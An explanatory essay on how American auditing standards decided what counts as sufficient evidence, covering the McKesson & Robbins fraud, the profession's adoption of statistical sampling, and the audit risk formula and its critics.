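# How professions revised evidence standards when new tools changed verification

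## What counts as enough evidence in an audit, and who decides?

Auditors, judges, mathematicians and election officials all vouch for claims that other people rely on, and each profession has rules or customs about how much checking must come first. New tools unsettle those rules. Since the 1950s, auditors have had to deal with statistical samples, computerised accounts, software that tests every transaction and, most recently, generative AI. In each case, somebody had to decide which results counted as evidence and how much evidence was enough. Auditing is a good place to study these decisions because auditors follow published, dated standards.

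A financial audit is an independent check of a company's financial statements, which show what it owns, what it owes and what it earned. Managers prepare the statements, and an outside accountant, the auditor, gathers evidence about them and publishes an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of publicly traded companies. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), an auditor should give a clean opinion only with enough evidence to conclude that the statements "are presented fairly, in all material respects" under the relevant accounting rules. The opinion covers the statements as a whole and is not a guarantee of each figure or a judgment about whether the company is a good investment.

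### Reasonable assurance

Auditors offer reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The oldest reason for stopping there is cost. *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), from the American Institute of Accountants, a professional body, opens with the Institute's 1939 argument that only an examination of every transaction could rule out fraud, and that the cost would be prohibitive for most businesses. The other reason is that documents can be false and some figures, such as the share of customers who will never pay, are estimates. *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1971), a training text from the US General Accounting Office, describes the auditor as generally relying on evidence that is "persuasive rather than convincing".

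An error or omission counts against a clean opinion only if it is material, meaning large enough to change the decision of a reasonable user of the accounts. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010) quotes the Supreme Court's test of whether a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Suppose a wholesaler reports a yearly profit of $3 million. Overstating its inventory by $2 million would be material, but a $400 petty cash error would not be, unless it pointed to a larger problem.

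To reach an opinion, the auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to quantity. Replies from three of Alder's 4,000 customers would not be sufficient evidence of what all of them owe. "Appropriate" refers to quality, meaning relevance and reliability. A customer's own letter about its debt is better evidence than a list typed by Alder's sales manager. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained second-hand. Riskier accounts need more evidence, and better evidence reduces the need for corroboration. But more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a thousand lists from the sales manager are worth about as much as one. This rule is relevant to any tool that makes checking easier.

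Auditors gather much of this evidence through two kinds of test. A test of controls, called a compliance test in older texts, checks whether the company's own checking procedures worked. At Alder, the auditor might take 60 payments and look for the second signature that company policy demands. A substantive test looks directly for errors in the recorded amounts. For example, the auditor writes to Alder's customers to ask what they owe and compares the replies with the ledger. A failed control does not prove that a figure is wrong, since a payment without its second signature may still be proper and correctly recorded. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, auditors therefore ordinarily expect a lower rate of misstatements than of control failures. Good controls let the auditor do less substantive testing, a trade-off that standard-setters later wrote as a formula.

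Both sorts of test often cover only a sample of items. Sampling risk is the chance that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item would. If the auditor checks 100 of Alder's 20,000 invoices, those 100 may be sound while many of the others are wrong. A larger sample lowers this risk, and a complete check removes it. Nonsampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an unsuitable test or an error the checker fails to see. An auditor who writes to every customer in Alder's ledger will learn nothing about sales that Alder never entered there. An auditor who cannot recognise a forged invoice will accept it even when checking every invoice.

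### Who writes the rules

A standard-setter decides what work a professional must do before giving an opinion. American auditors at first set their own standards through the American Institute of Accountants, which became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in 1957. *Statements on Auditing Procedure* lists 54 statements that the Institute's Committee on Auditing Procedure issued between 1939 and 1972. The Auditing Standards Executive Committee succeeded that committee, and the Auditing Standards Board took over in 1978. A separate committee dealt with statistical sampling. The Institute's members also adopted ten short general standards, one of which called for "sufficient competent evidential matter", the older term for sufficient appropriate evidence.

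After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved the job of setting standards for public-company audits from the profession to the new PCAOB. The PCAOB sets these standards by rule (release reproduced in AICPA, 2004), and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, approves them. The wording of the standards took much longer to change. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis. About two decades later, a notice in the Federal Register (2024) presented *AS 1000* as the replacement for the group on auditors' general responsibilities. The AICPA still sets standards for audits of private companies.

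Elsewhere, many countries adopt or adapt the International Standards on Auditing, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the UK versions, as the Auditing Practices Board once did. These bodies do not revise their standards together. When the PCAOB revised its rules on confirmation (asking an outside party to verify a balance in writing) in 2023, the accounting news site IAS Plus noted in *PCAOB AS 2310* that the international and Canadian standards remained unchanged.

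### Permission, guidance and requirement

Auditing standards can permit a procedure without requiring it, leaving auditors free to use it or not. Statistical sampling has long had that status. In 1971, the GAO outline listed it as something auditors may consider. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, published by the National Academies Press, notes that the AICPA's standards of the early 1980s did not require it. The PCAOB accepts both statistical and nonstatistical samples when auditors apply them properly.

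Guidance recommends or explains a way of working, but departing from it does not by itself breach a standard. Wisconsin's accountancy institute, WICPA, reported in *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) that the PCAOB had released examples in October 2025 of how to judge electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then passed to its auditor. The examples are guidance, but *AS 1105* itself requires the auditor to evaluate the information.

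The PCAOB's *Rule 3101* sets three levels of responsibility, each marked by a verb. "Must" marks a duty the auditor has to fulfill in every case to which it applies. "Should" marks a presumptive duty, which the auditor has to fulfill unless they demonstrate and document that other work met the standard's objectives. "May" marks something the auditor has to think about but is free to decline. "Should consider" makes only the considering presumptively mandatory, not the action. While the rule was awaiting approval, one commenter told the SEC that overusing "must" could lead to "unthinking performance" by auditors, and the SEC replied that the PCAOB expected to use the word sparingly.

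### McKesson & Robbins

Before 1939, American auditors could choose whether to confirm receivables (the money customers owe) and whether to observe the counting of inventory (the goods in stock). Both procedures became mandatory because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

Price, Waterhouse & Co. certified the company's 1937 accounts, which showed assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of that did not exist. According to the SEC's 1940 report, summarised in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the false assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables and $75,000 in the bank, all from an imaginary trade in crude drugs. The president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him, also under false names.

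On paper, McKesson bought drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept the goods in their own warehouses. A selling agent, W.W. Smith & Company, sold them to foreign customers, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts for Coster. The customers were real firms but had done no such business with McKesson.

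Price, Waterhouse did a great deal of checking. Its auditors testified that they compared inventory sheets with stock records, prices with invoices and trade journals, and customers' balances with later collections, according to a letter the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent to members during the SEC's hearings. They also received confirmations of the stored goods from the Canadian suppliers, by post, at their own offices. The confirmations appear to have been forgeries. The auditors did not write to the customers, because Coster had asked them not to and they thought it unnecessary. The accounts showed large collections after the year end, and W.W. Smith guaranteed losses up to $900,000. That was about a tenth of the receivables that turned out to be imaginary. Time's *ACCOUNTING* reported that when the news broke, a Price, Waterhouse man exclaimed that the crude drug department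 was "the best-run department in the business".

The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. By the SEC's figures, the auditors spent about 3 percent of their time on the two units where the fraud occurred, which held roughly 30 percent of the reported assets. They spent the rest on other parts of the company, mostly its wholesale houses.

After hearing 46 witnesses, the SEC found that the audits had substantially conformed to what the profession then considered mandatory, but that the auditors had lacked vigilance and should have caught the overstatement. Price, Waterhouse maintained that a balance-sheet examination could not be expected to detect a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the extra work. The SEC rejected this defense and what it took to be the implication, that only a check of every transaction would have exposed the fraud. In a complete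 check, the same staff would have gone through "a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious" papers. In modern terms, this was nonsampling risk, which checking more transactions would not have removed because the auditors needed evidence from sources Coster and his brothers did not control.

A letter to almost any of the foreign customers would probably have brought a denial. Observing the inventory would have been less certain to expose the fraud. Until about 1935, the imaginary drugs were supposedly in McKesson's plant at Bridgeport, Connecticut, where a visitor could have looked for them. After that, they were supposedly in Canada with the dummy suppliers named on the forged confirmations.

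The profession changed its standards before the SEC reported. The McKesson fraud became public around 5 December 1938, and on 9 May 1939 the Institute's council adopted a report that made two steps generally accepted procedure. Members approved a revised version in September. Where the amounts were significant, auditors were now to attend the inventory count and to confirm receivables with the debtors "wherever practicable and reasonable". They could still decide how many debtors to write to, and when. For goods held by outsiders, the Institute still accepted written confirmation, but it required further inquiries where the goods were a large part of the assets, as they were at McKesson.

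In May the Institute had wanted auditors to disclose any omission of the new steps. The September version also dropped that demand in cases that did not call for a formal exception, because the Institute argued that readers took such remarks for hidden reservations. In the PCAOB's later terms, the 1939 rule was a "should" rather than a "must". An auditor who could not carry out the steps had to justify the opinion some other way. The SEC considered writing detailed audit procedures of its own but decided to leave them to the profession unless experience proved that a mistake.

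*The Changing Constellations of Audit Quality* (Toh, 2016) questions whether scandals drive audit reform, pointing out that concern about audit quality was often rising before the failures that supposedly caused it. McKesson partly supports this doubt. Many accountants already used both procedures and thought them better practice, and the SEC found a substantial body of authoritative opinion in favour of physical contact with inventory. The scandal ended the argument among auditors in about five months and made both procedures, previously optional, required by default.

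Standard-setters have kept adjusting the details. Under the confirmation standard the PCAOB adopted in 2023, auditors must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies themselves, and a request that asks customers to reply only if they disagree does not provide enough evidence by itself.

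## How did statistical sampling become an accepted audit method?

Auditors tested samples long before they used statistics. Sayad (1958), in *Statistical Sampling Techniques and Their Application to Inventories*, traced "test-checking" to accounting literature of the 1890s and early 1900s. The auditor picked some entries by judgement, checked them, and trusted the rest if few were wrong. But auditors didn't know what chance a given entry had of being picked, so they couldn't measure how much risk remained after the test.

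*Minimum Standards for Testing and Sampling Procedures* (Bowles, 1951) listed problems with audit testing in practice. A planned 5 percent test might shrink to 4 percent when the budgeted hours ran out. Auditors fell into habits, such as testing April and August every year, and they almost never tested February, when they were still busy with the December balance sheet. Some left coloured pencil ticks in the ledgers, from which an interested clerk could work out what the next audit would probably cover. The fee, an illness or the auditor's mood could change the size of a test, because the profession had set no minimum.

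For the AICPA's *Case study on the extent of audit samples* (1955), eight accountants independently decided how much testing the same company needed. Stoker (1971) gave some of the results in *Using Statistics in Auditing*. The proposed inventory counts ranged from 5 to 60 percent of the value, and the tests of sales invoices ranged from 20 percent of one month's invoices to all invoices from two months. Some of the spread could come from accountants doing less of one test and more of another, but the eight plans are unlikely to have left the same risk of a wrong opinion.

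### Borrowing from the factory

In 1933 a practitioner named Carman published "The Efficacy of Tests", which Toh describes as an attempt to quantify the risk that an audit sample would miss a fraud. For example, if 1 percent of entries are false and the auditor picks at random, each pick has a 99 percent chance of being a true entry. A sample of 100 entries will then miss every false one about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5 percent. Auditors ignored the idea until 1942, when another practitioner, Prytherch, took it up and noted how little had been written about probability in auditing.

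The Second World War made sampling respectable in industry. The physicist and engineer Walter Shewhart helped write standards that let inspectors judge a batch of munitions from a sample instead of examining every unit, and courses across the United States trained 7,553 people in the new methods. The National Defense Research Committee developed sequential sampling, a version in which the inspector decides after each result whether to stop or continue. Bowles, drawing on a new book by the accounting professor Lawrence Vance, proposed sequential sampling to auditors.

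The auditor first sets two error rates and two levels of risk. In Bowles's example, an error rate of 0.1 percent is acceptable and a rate of 3 percent is not. The auditor will tolerate a 10 percent chance of passing bad records and a 5 percent chance of failing good ones. If the first 77 items contain no errors, the auditor can stop and accept the whole set.

The 77 comes from comparing how likely a clean run is under each error rate. If 3 percent of the records are wrong, each random draw has a 0.97 chance of being clean. If 0.1 percent are wrong, the chance is 0.999. After n clean draws, the run is (0.97/0.999)^n times as likely under the 3 percent rate as under the 0.1 percent rate. The auditor accepts the records once this ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which happens at n = 77. An error raises the ratio, and the auditor has to draw more items or reject the records.

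The formula does not include the size of the population. One of Bowles's colleagues could not believe that a sample of 77 items was as good for a population of 100 million as for one of a million. Bowles asked whether he had ever tested the Pacific with his toe, and what percentage of it he thought he had sampled. The comparison works because seawater is well mixed, but ledgers are not, so the 77 items have to be drawn at random. Bowles also conceded that the method counts errors and ignores their size, so a one-cent mistake counts the same as a $100,000 mistake. This weakness mattered more to auditors than to munitions inspectors.

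Manufacturers meanwhile began to use sampling in their own accounts. At Minneapolis-Honeywell, statisticians who had used it for quality control proposed valuing the inventory from a sample, and the company's somewhat sceptical accountants agreed to try. Sayad, a partner at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, described the trials, which amounted to a validation study, a test of a checking method on cases whose true answers are known. In 1953 the company counted all of the roughly 5,000 items in one department, then valued them again from a random sample of 500. The estimate was within a tenth of one percent of the value from the full count.

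In 1955, with the statistician W. Edwards Deming as consultant, the company valued all its unfinished goods by sample and by full count, and the results were within 0.8 percent of each other. It didn't drop the full count until 1956, after three years of comparisons. The inventory then took 16 hours instead of five days. To control nonsampling risk, such as crews miscounting the sampled lots, quality control staff recounted 30 lots in each department and could reject the department's figures if they found too many mistakes.

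### The committee of 1956

In November 1956 the American Institute of Accountants, soon to become the AICPA, set up a Committee on Statistical Sampling to advise its standard-setter, the Committee on Auditing Procedure. Nine of the 11 original members were practitioners, and the other two, Vance and Howard Stettler, were academics. The chairman, Robert Trueblood, was a partner at Touche, Niven, Bailey & Smart. He already belonged to a Pittsburgh group of accountants and statisticians, whose work he and his colleague Cooper had described in *Research and Practice in Statistical Applications to Accounting, Auditing, and Management Control* (1955). According to EBSCO's *Statistical Applications in Accounting*, the group found that many published applications did not meet its principles and decided to run its own studies.

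*Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession* (Tucker and Lordi, 1997) describes four lines of research at the Institute: case studies, legal opinions, a review of the mathematics, and joint work with the American Statistical Association. The case studies examined whether traditional practice was good enough, and differences among the eight accountants suggested it was not. The mathematical review considered whether the theory behind the new methods was sound.

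Auditors could not derive the sampling formulas themselves, and the statisticians who could needed auditors to tell them what an audit had to find out. Richard Cyert, the academic who worked with Trueblood in Pittsburgh, recalled asking how much it would matter if an estimate were off by different amounts, until an auditor could put a number on the error he would tolerate.

The legal opinions dealt with liability. In a 1957 textbook, Trueblood and Cyert asked what would happen if "a competent statistician were to demonstrate mathematically" in court that an auditor's sampling was unjustified. An auditor who had picked April and August to test out of habit would have no good answer. Lawsuits were also becoming expensive. The cost of Price Waterhouse's liability insurance rose significantly in the 1950s after plaintiffs won a $1.4 million settlement from another accounting firm.

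The committee also wanted to know whether using only some of the statistician's methods would create a new legal risk for auditors. If an auditor drew a random sample but judged the results without statistical methods, an opposing expert could hold the work to statistical standards that it did not meet. The committee sent a statement to the Committee on Auditing Procedure only after the Institute had received opinions from its own counsel and an outside adviser. Tucker and Lordi think these opinions played a key role in the profession's eventual acceptance of sampling.

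Haskins & Sells put its own sampling plan through similar checks. Stoker, who worked there, recounted that over two years of field trials the firm obtained a review by its lawyers, a second mathematical review by a statistician with little accounting experience, and a review by five partners with no special mathematical background.

The hope that statistical sampling would give auditors a better defense in court went largely untested. Johnson (1976), of the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, commented in *Discussant's Response to An Examination of the Status of Probability Sampling* on a survey of court cases that had found no audit case about sampling. Johnson saw no evidence that a statistical sample would protect an auditor better than a judgemental one, and worried that an "aura of acceptability" would mislead auditors. Plaintiffs had more promising grounds for challenge, such as the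 auditor's view of what was material. Toh writes that the defensibility of sampling carried no weight in court, but Johnson's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because no court had yet decided the question for an audit.

### The practitioners' objections

Many auditors feared that formulas would replace their judgement. In 1949 the practitioner Peloubet asked in the *Journal of Accountancy* whether statistical sampling suited auditing. Deming replied there in March 1950 that the statistical method "does not supplant judgments: it supplements judgment".

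That was not quite true, and Stoker was more frank about this two decades later. He agreed that auditors would still decide how large an error mattered and how far to trust the company's controls, but the plan would then determine how many items to test and how to pick them. Stoker thought this was an improvement, and cited the eight accountants as an example of the kind of judgement that statistics should replace.

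Other objections were technical. A practitioner named Hill wrote in 1958 that the logic of statistical sampling made sense but that statisticians had not yet proven to accountants that it applied to financial statements. Auditors had trouble defining the population and the unit to sample, and the published tables did not suit their work. Accounting populations were also extremely skewed, with a few items making up most of the value. At Minneapolis-Honeywell, 6 percent of the lots of unfinished goods accounted for 54.6 percent of the value. A simple random sample of such a population consists mostly of low-value items and can easily miss the few high-value ones.

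To deal with skew, Honeywell counted every lot worth more than $500 and sampled a tenth of the rest. Haskins & Sells instead had a plan that gave larger items a greater chance of selection, which Tucker (1994) dates to 1962.

Hill had a point about the tables, as Sayad's own talk shows. Sayad told his audience that for 10,000 inventory items, a sample of 2,568 would give a total value within 1 percent of the truth at 95 percent confidence, and that 795 would be enough for a 2 percent margin. Both figures are within about one item of what the standard formula gives for estimating an error rate of around 10 percent to within one or two percentage points, so they appear to come from a table for percentages. But the sample needed to estimate a total value depends on how much the items differ in value. A warehouse of identically priced goods needs a far smaller sample than one with a few expensive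 machines among boxes of screws.

Better tables alone would not have been enough, because auditors needed a different kind of result than factories did. Acceptance sampling, the usual wartime technique, led to a decision to accept or reject a batch, but an auditor who finds errors in a ledger wants to know their total in dollars. Stringer (1972), in *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, described a deeper difficulty, that of defining the aims of an audit in terms that statistics could measure and then combining the measurements with everything else the auditor knew. Stringer, also of Haskins & Sells, wanted auditors to use more statistics. Johnson was more doubtful but gave much the same reason for their slow progress.

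### Permission, 1962 to 1966

The committee published its first report in the *Journal of Accountancy* in February 1962, more than five years after it was formed. The committee held that statistical sampling "is permitted under generally accepted auditing standards" and that the auditor decides how good the statistical result has to be.

A statistical estimate comes with a margin of error, called its precision, and a confidence level, called its reliability. An auditor might estimate from a sample that inventory is overstated by $40,000, give or take $15,000, with 95 percent confidence. The formulas produce these figures but do not determine whether they are good enough to support an opinion. The committee called that an auditing decision and left it to judgement, as it was for auditors who did not use statistics. This turned Deming's reply to Peloubet into policy. Two auditors could therefore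 follow the report, use correct formulas and still demand very different amounts of evidence.

In December 1963 the Committee on Auditing Procedure added sampling to its own literature with Statement No. 33. The statement said that the auditor "might consider using" statistical techniques, which had proved advantageous "in certain instances". Stringer thought this wording less enthusiastic and less well informed than the sampling committee's. But it carried more authority because it came from the senior committee.

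In its next report, in July 1964, the sampling committee again called the method "permissive rather than mandatory" but began to explain how an auditor should choose the sample's precision and reliability. It tied precision, the margin of error, to materiality, which is how large a misstatement must be to matter. Stoker later gave the example of a million-dollar balance sheet on which an error of $10,000 would be immaterial, so the margin of error could be as large as $10,000. The committee tied reliability, the confidence level, to how much other support the auditor had. A material error reaches the published accounts only if it occurs and the auditor fails to detect it. Good internal controls make such errors less likely to occur, so the auditor can accept a lower confidence level from the sample. The committee gave no figures, and the Institute published none until 1972.

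Johnson doubted that auditors could apply this consistently. His own firm gave supervision great weight when it evaluated controls, but the profession had not agreed on how to evaluate them. He was certain auditors would disagree about how much poor supervision should change a sampling plan.

By 1966, clients' use of sampling was forcing auditors to deal with statistics. American auditors had been expected to attend the inventory count since 1939, and companies such as Honeywell no longer counted everything. In Statement No. 36, issued in August 1966, the Committee on Auditing Procedure accepted that a company might not need a complete annual count if its methods were reliable enough. If the client used sampling, the auditor now had to be satisfied that the plan was statistically valid, that the client had applied it properly, and that the precision and reliability were reasonable. Auditors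 could still choose not to use statistics in their own tests, but they had to be able to judge a client's use of them. This was the closest the standards of the 1960s came to requiring statistical knowledge.

By 1975, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Communications Commission required probability sampling for statistical evidence presented to them, according to Deming's *On Some Critical Points in Survey Sampling* (1975). Auditors could still choose whether to use it. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* and found that the firms differed in both their sampling methods and the inputs they used for them.

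### Why did auditors adopt it?

Historians disagree about what drove these decisions. Tucker and Lordi argue that auditors were unhappy with traditional sampling and could see statistics working in other professions and in industry, including in the accounts of large corporations. They also think the change would have taken significantly longer without Trueblood, Stringer and Oscar Gellein, who followed Trueblood as chairman.

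According to Toh's summary, Michael Power (1992) argued that statistical sampling rationalised what auditors were already doing and gave it scientific authority. Carpenter and Dirsmith (1993) saw it as a way for the profession to modify and control its own expert knowledge. Toh, whose thesis Power supervised, argues that several conditions had to coincide: the post-war prestige of the decision sciences, complaints that accounting practice was not uniform, pressure to make audits more efficient, and unusually close cooperation between practitioners and academics. Even then, people and textbooks had to connect statistics with auditing before the method could become accepted.

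The delay after 1933 suggests that technical merit alone does not explain why auditors accepted sampling, since they had known the basic idea for more than twenty years before the Institute formed a committee. The delay fits Toh's account well, but Toh's list of conditions is broad enough to fit many histories, and a single case cannot show which conditions were necessary.

Auditors' actual use of sampling is harder to interpret. Toh cites research showing that practice varied, with use concentrated in the larger firms, and that sampling gained ground only in the 1980s, well after textbooks had taken it up. Power takes this gap between textbooks and practice as a sign that the books served to justify auditing as a science. But Stringer and Johnson both reported that auditors had trouble fitting sampling to their work, which would have slowed its spread even if it was a real improvement.

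Haskins & Sells is the best evidence for the technical explanation. Stringer began work there in 1958, found the existing sampling plans unsuitable, and brought in the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan to help devise a new one. If the firm had only wanted statistics to make its existing practice look more rigorous, it could have adopted a factory method and left its tests alone. Stringer also gave the firm's auditors a case and asked them to set sample sizes, and recalled that the partners "were shocked and dismayed" by how far apart the answers were. By 1971, Stoker said, his office used statistical sampling on virtually every engagement and had saved significant time on many of them. Stoker was promoting his own firm's method, and working papers from before and after the change would be better evidence, but he does describe auditors changing what they did.

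The Institute's behaviour looks more like what Power, and Carpenter and Dirsmith, describe. It sought legal opinions before permitting sampling, and its terms left auditors in control of every number that mattered. Caution could explain some of this. Stringer recalled that in 1964 the sampling committee thought numerical criteria premature. Tucker and Lordi found that the national firms shared their experiments freely, which is hard to reconcile with firms seeking private advantage but doesn't rule out a profession protecting its collective interests.

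In 1972, Stringer described an episode that caution about the mathematics does not explain. The Committee on Auditing Procedure was drafting a statement on internal control, and early drafts discussed statistical sampling in the main text. Some members objected that this would give too much prominence to a method auditors were free to ignore, and the committee moved the discussion to the appendices.

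## How did standard-setters put numbers on sufficient evidence?

In November 1972 the Committee on Auditing Procedure issued Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 54 (SAP 54), on internal control. Its appendices contained the profession's first published figures for how much evidence is enough. Appendix A reprinted the sampling committee's 1964 report, which had tied precision to materiality, and reliability to the auditor's other grounds for an opinion. Appendix B was new, though Stringer had described a draft of it in his talk earlier that year.

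For a test of controls, the draft suggested a reliability of 95 percent and an upper limit of 5 percent on deviations, meaning transactions on which staff had not followed the control. An auditor who could be 95 percent confident that the deviation rate was no higher than 5 percent could rely on the control as heavily as the standards allowed. Otherwise, the auditor had to rely on it less and do more substantive testing. The committee could tolerate one deviation in twenty because control failures usually outnumber errors in the recorded amounts.

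The two figures together determine a sample size. If staff skip a control on 5 percent of payments, the chance that n random payments show no deviation is 0.95^n. This chance first falls below 5 percent at n = 59, so 59 payments without a deviation are enough. A sample of 20 is too small, because a company with a 5 percent deviation rate would produce 20 payments without a deviation about 36 percent of the time.

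The draft gave a range of reliability levels for substantive tests. An auditor who placed little or no reliance on the company's controls needed 95 percent reliability from the sample, and an auditor who trusted the controls could accept less. The draft didn't let auditors go down to zero and skip substantive tests altogether, because controls depend on people, who get tired, misunderstand instructions and sometimes collude. An individual auditor has little basis for estimating how likely such failures are at a particular company, so the committee planned to set a common limit by its collective judgement, but it hadn't yet chosen the number when Stringer spoke.

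### Multiplying the risks

Stringer also showed how to find the reliability for cases in between. The 1964 report had already split the risk into two events, a material error getting into the company's records and the auditor missing it. The chance of both is the chance that such an error gets in multiplied by the chance that the auditor misses it if it does.

Let X be the chance that a material error would occur if the company had no controls. If controls remove a share C of that risk, X(1 − C) remains. If the auditor's tests have a chance R of missing such an error, the combined risk is X(1 − C)R. Stringer fixed the combined risk at 0.05X, which gives R = 0.05/(1 − C), the formula behind his table.

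| Reliance on controls (C) | Risk that remains | Allowed risk that the tests miss the error (R) | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00X | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.50X | 10% | 90% |
| 75% | 0.25X | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.20X | 25% | 75% |
| 85% | 0.15X | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.10X | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who thinks controls remove 80 percent of the risk can accept a 25 percent chance that the tests miss a material error, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The combined risk is this product multiplied by X. Nobody knew X, but Stringer thought experience clearly showed it to be well below 1, so the combined risk would be well below 5 percent. The allowed risk rises steeply towards the bottom of the table. Moving from 80 to 90 percent reliance doubles it from 25 to 50 percent, and few auditors could say with confidence whether a client's controls removed 80 or 90 percent of the risk.

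Later standards separated the factors further. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39), which replaced the appendices in 1981, had a separate term for analytical procedures, in which the auditor compares figures with what other data would lead one to expect. SAS 47 then added inherent risk, the term Stringer had left as X. The PCAOB still prints the result in an appendix to its sampling standard:

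TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the audit risk the auditor will accept, the chance that a misstatement as large as the account can tolerate goes undetected. IR is inherent risk, how susceptible the account is to a material misstatement before any controls. CR is control risk, the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. AP is the chance that analytical procedures and other substantive tests also miss it. TD is the allowable chance that the remaining test, the detailed check of individual items, misses it.

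Suppose an auditor is testing the receivables of Alder, an imaginary wholesaler, and will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. The auditor sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1. The auditor estimates that Alder's controls would miss a material misstatement about half the time, and that comparing receivables with sales and past collections would miss 40 percent of the misstatements the controls missed. Then TD = 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25.

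To turn this into a sample size, suppose a misstatement becomes intolerable when 5 percent of the dollars in the balance are false. The auditor draws dollars at random and checks the invoice each belongs to. The chance that n draws all miss the false dollars is 0.95^n, which falls below 25 percent at n = 28. If the auditor did not rely on Alder's controls and did no analytical procedures, TD would be 5 percent and the sample would need 59 draws, about twice as many.

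### From criteria to examples

The draft figures survived, but with a weaker status. *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework* (Kinney, 1984) reports that the 5 percent deviation rate and the 5 percent risk of relying too much on a control first appeared in SAP 54 as an example of reasonable levels, and that SAS 39 kept them. Kinney, an accounting professor, had taken part in the Auditing Standards Board's deliberations. Stringer had called the draft figures "quantitative criteria or guidelines", which suggests something firmer than an example.

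The same numbers are still in the PCAOB standard. An auditor who wants strong assurance from a test of controls "might decide" that a tolerable rate of 5 percent or less is reasonable, or 10 percent or more if other evidence is available. A footnote mentions a risk of 5 to 10 percent for auditors who prefer to express risk in numbers. The appendix has a table for substantive tests with a 5 percent audit risk, chosen "for illustrative purposes".

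That table also follows the draft in not letting controls replace substantive testing. Its lowest value for control risk is 10 percent, on the premise that no control is completely effective. If analytical procedures have not reduced the risk, a control risk of 10 percent allows a TD of 50 percent, the same as in the last row of Stringer's table. Auditors can omit the test of details only when analytical procedures, which are themselves substantive tests, have also reduced the risk.

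The adopted text included a formula from the start, but auditors needed more than that to plan a sample. In *Controlling Audit Risks*, Roberts (1980) cited the formula in section 320B of the auditing standards, where the AICPA had placed Appendix B, and offered a method to make this "conceptual formula operational".

The figures were presented as examples but came to be used as rules. Leslie (1984) wrote in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* that the 5 percent audit risk "nonetheless seems to have become a standard". Leslie worked at the Canadian firm Clarkson Gordon and wanted auditors to share one clearly defined objective but be free to choose how to reach it. Kinney pointed out that Leslie had no evidence for the related claim that the two 5 percent figures for tests of controls had become standard worldwide.

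### Is the answer falsely exact?

Critics usually complain that the formula combines guesses with measurements and produces a percentage that looks measured. The sampling risk comes from probability theory, but the control risk is an opinion. At Alder, lowering the control risk from 50 percent to 30 percent raises TD to about 42 percent and cuts the sample from 28 draws to 18. Raising it to 70 percent instead lowers TD to about 18 percent and increases the sample to 34. Two competent auditors could easily disagree by that much about the same controls.

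Stringer called this criticism "somewhat annoying, but nevertheless completely accurate". He replied that putting numbers on some of the elements, by judgement if necessary, was more rational than judging everything at once when some of it could be measured. He also thought auditors could better judge how far to rely on controls, which they knew from experience, than choose a reliability level for a sample in the abstract.

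This argument supports using the formula for planning, because two auditors who want samples of 18 and 34 can trace the difference to their views of Alder's controls and argue about those. It gives little support to the claim that the finished audit has a 5 percent risk, since that figure is no more reliable than the worst guess that went into it. The PCAOB appendix accordingly describes the model as a general relationship that some auditors find useful, not as a formula covering every factor.

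Leslie raised a different objection, which would hold even if every input were exact. The formula gives the chance that an error occurs and the auditor misses it. That can differ greatly from what the reader of a clean opinion wants to know, which is the chance that the accounts are wrong given that the auditor found nothing.

In Leslie's figures, controls miss 30 percent of material errors, analytical procedures miss 40 percent of those, and the test of details misses 25 percent of the remainder, so 3 percent of material errors get through. If 750 of 1,000 accounts contain a material error, the auditors miss 22.5 of them and also pass the 250 sound accounts. Of the 272.5 accounts that pass, 8.3 percent are wrong, but the formula with inherent risk included gives 0.75 × 0.03, or 2.25 percent. If only 250 of the 1,000 accounts contain an error, 7.5 of the 757.5 accounts that pass are wrong,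 or about 1 percent, which is close to the formula's 0.75 percent.

So the formula is most misleading at companies where errors are likely. Leslie calculated that an auditor who wanted a true 3 percent risk in the first case would need a sample 1.77 times as large as under SAS 39. SAS 47 had instead reduced the sample to 0.79 times the SAS 39 size by adding inherent risk. Some members of the AICPA task force on the subject worried that auditors under competitive pressure would use a low inherent risk as an excuse to do less work. A Canadian study group had recommended a version of the formula that included Leslie's correction.

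Kinney agreed with most of this but noted that Leslie's correction was incomplete. It assumed that every sound account passes, but tests sometimes raise false alarms. Allowing for those raises the risk in the second case from about 1.0 percent to 1.2 percent. Kinney doubted that the problem was as serious in practice, because an auditor who expected a material error would probably try to estimate it so that the client could correct it, rather than run a pass-or-fail test. Kinney was more concerned that auditors had already been allowing for low inherent risk when they rated controls and would now count it twice.

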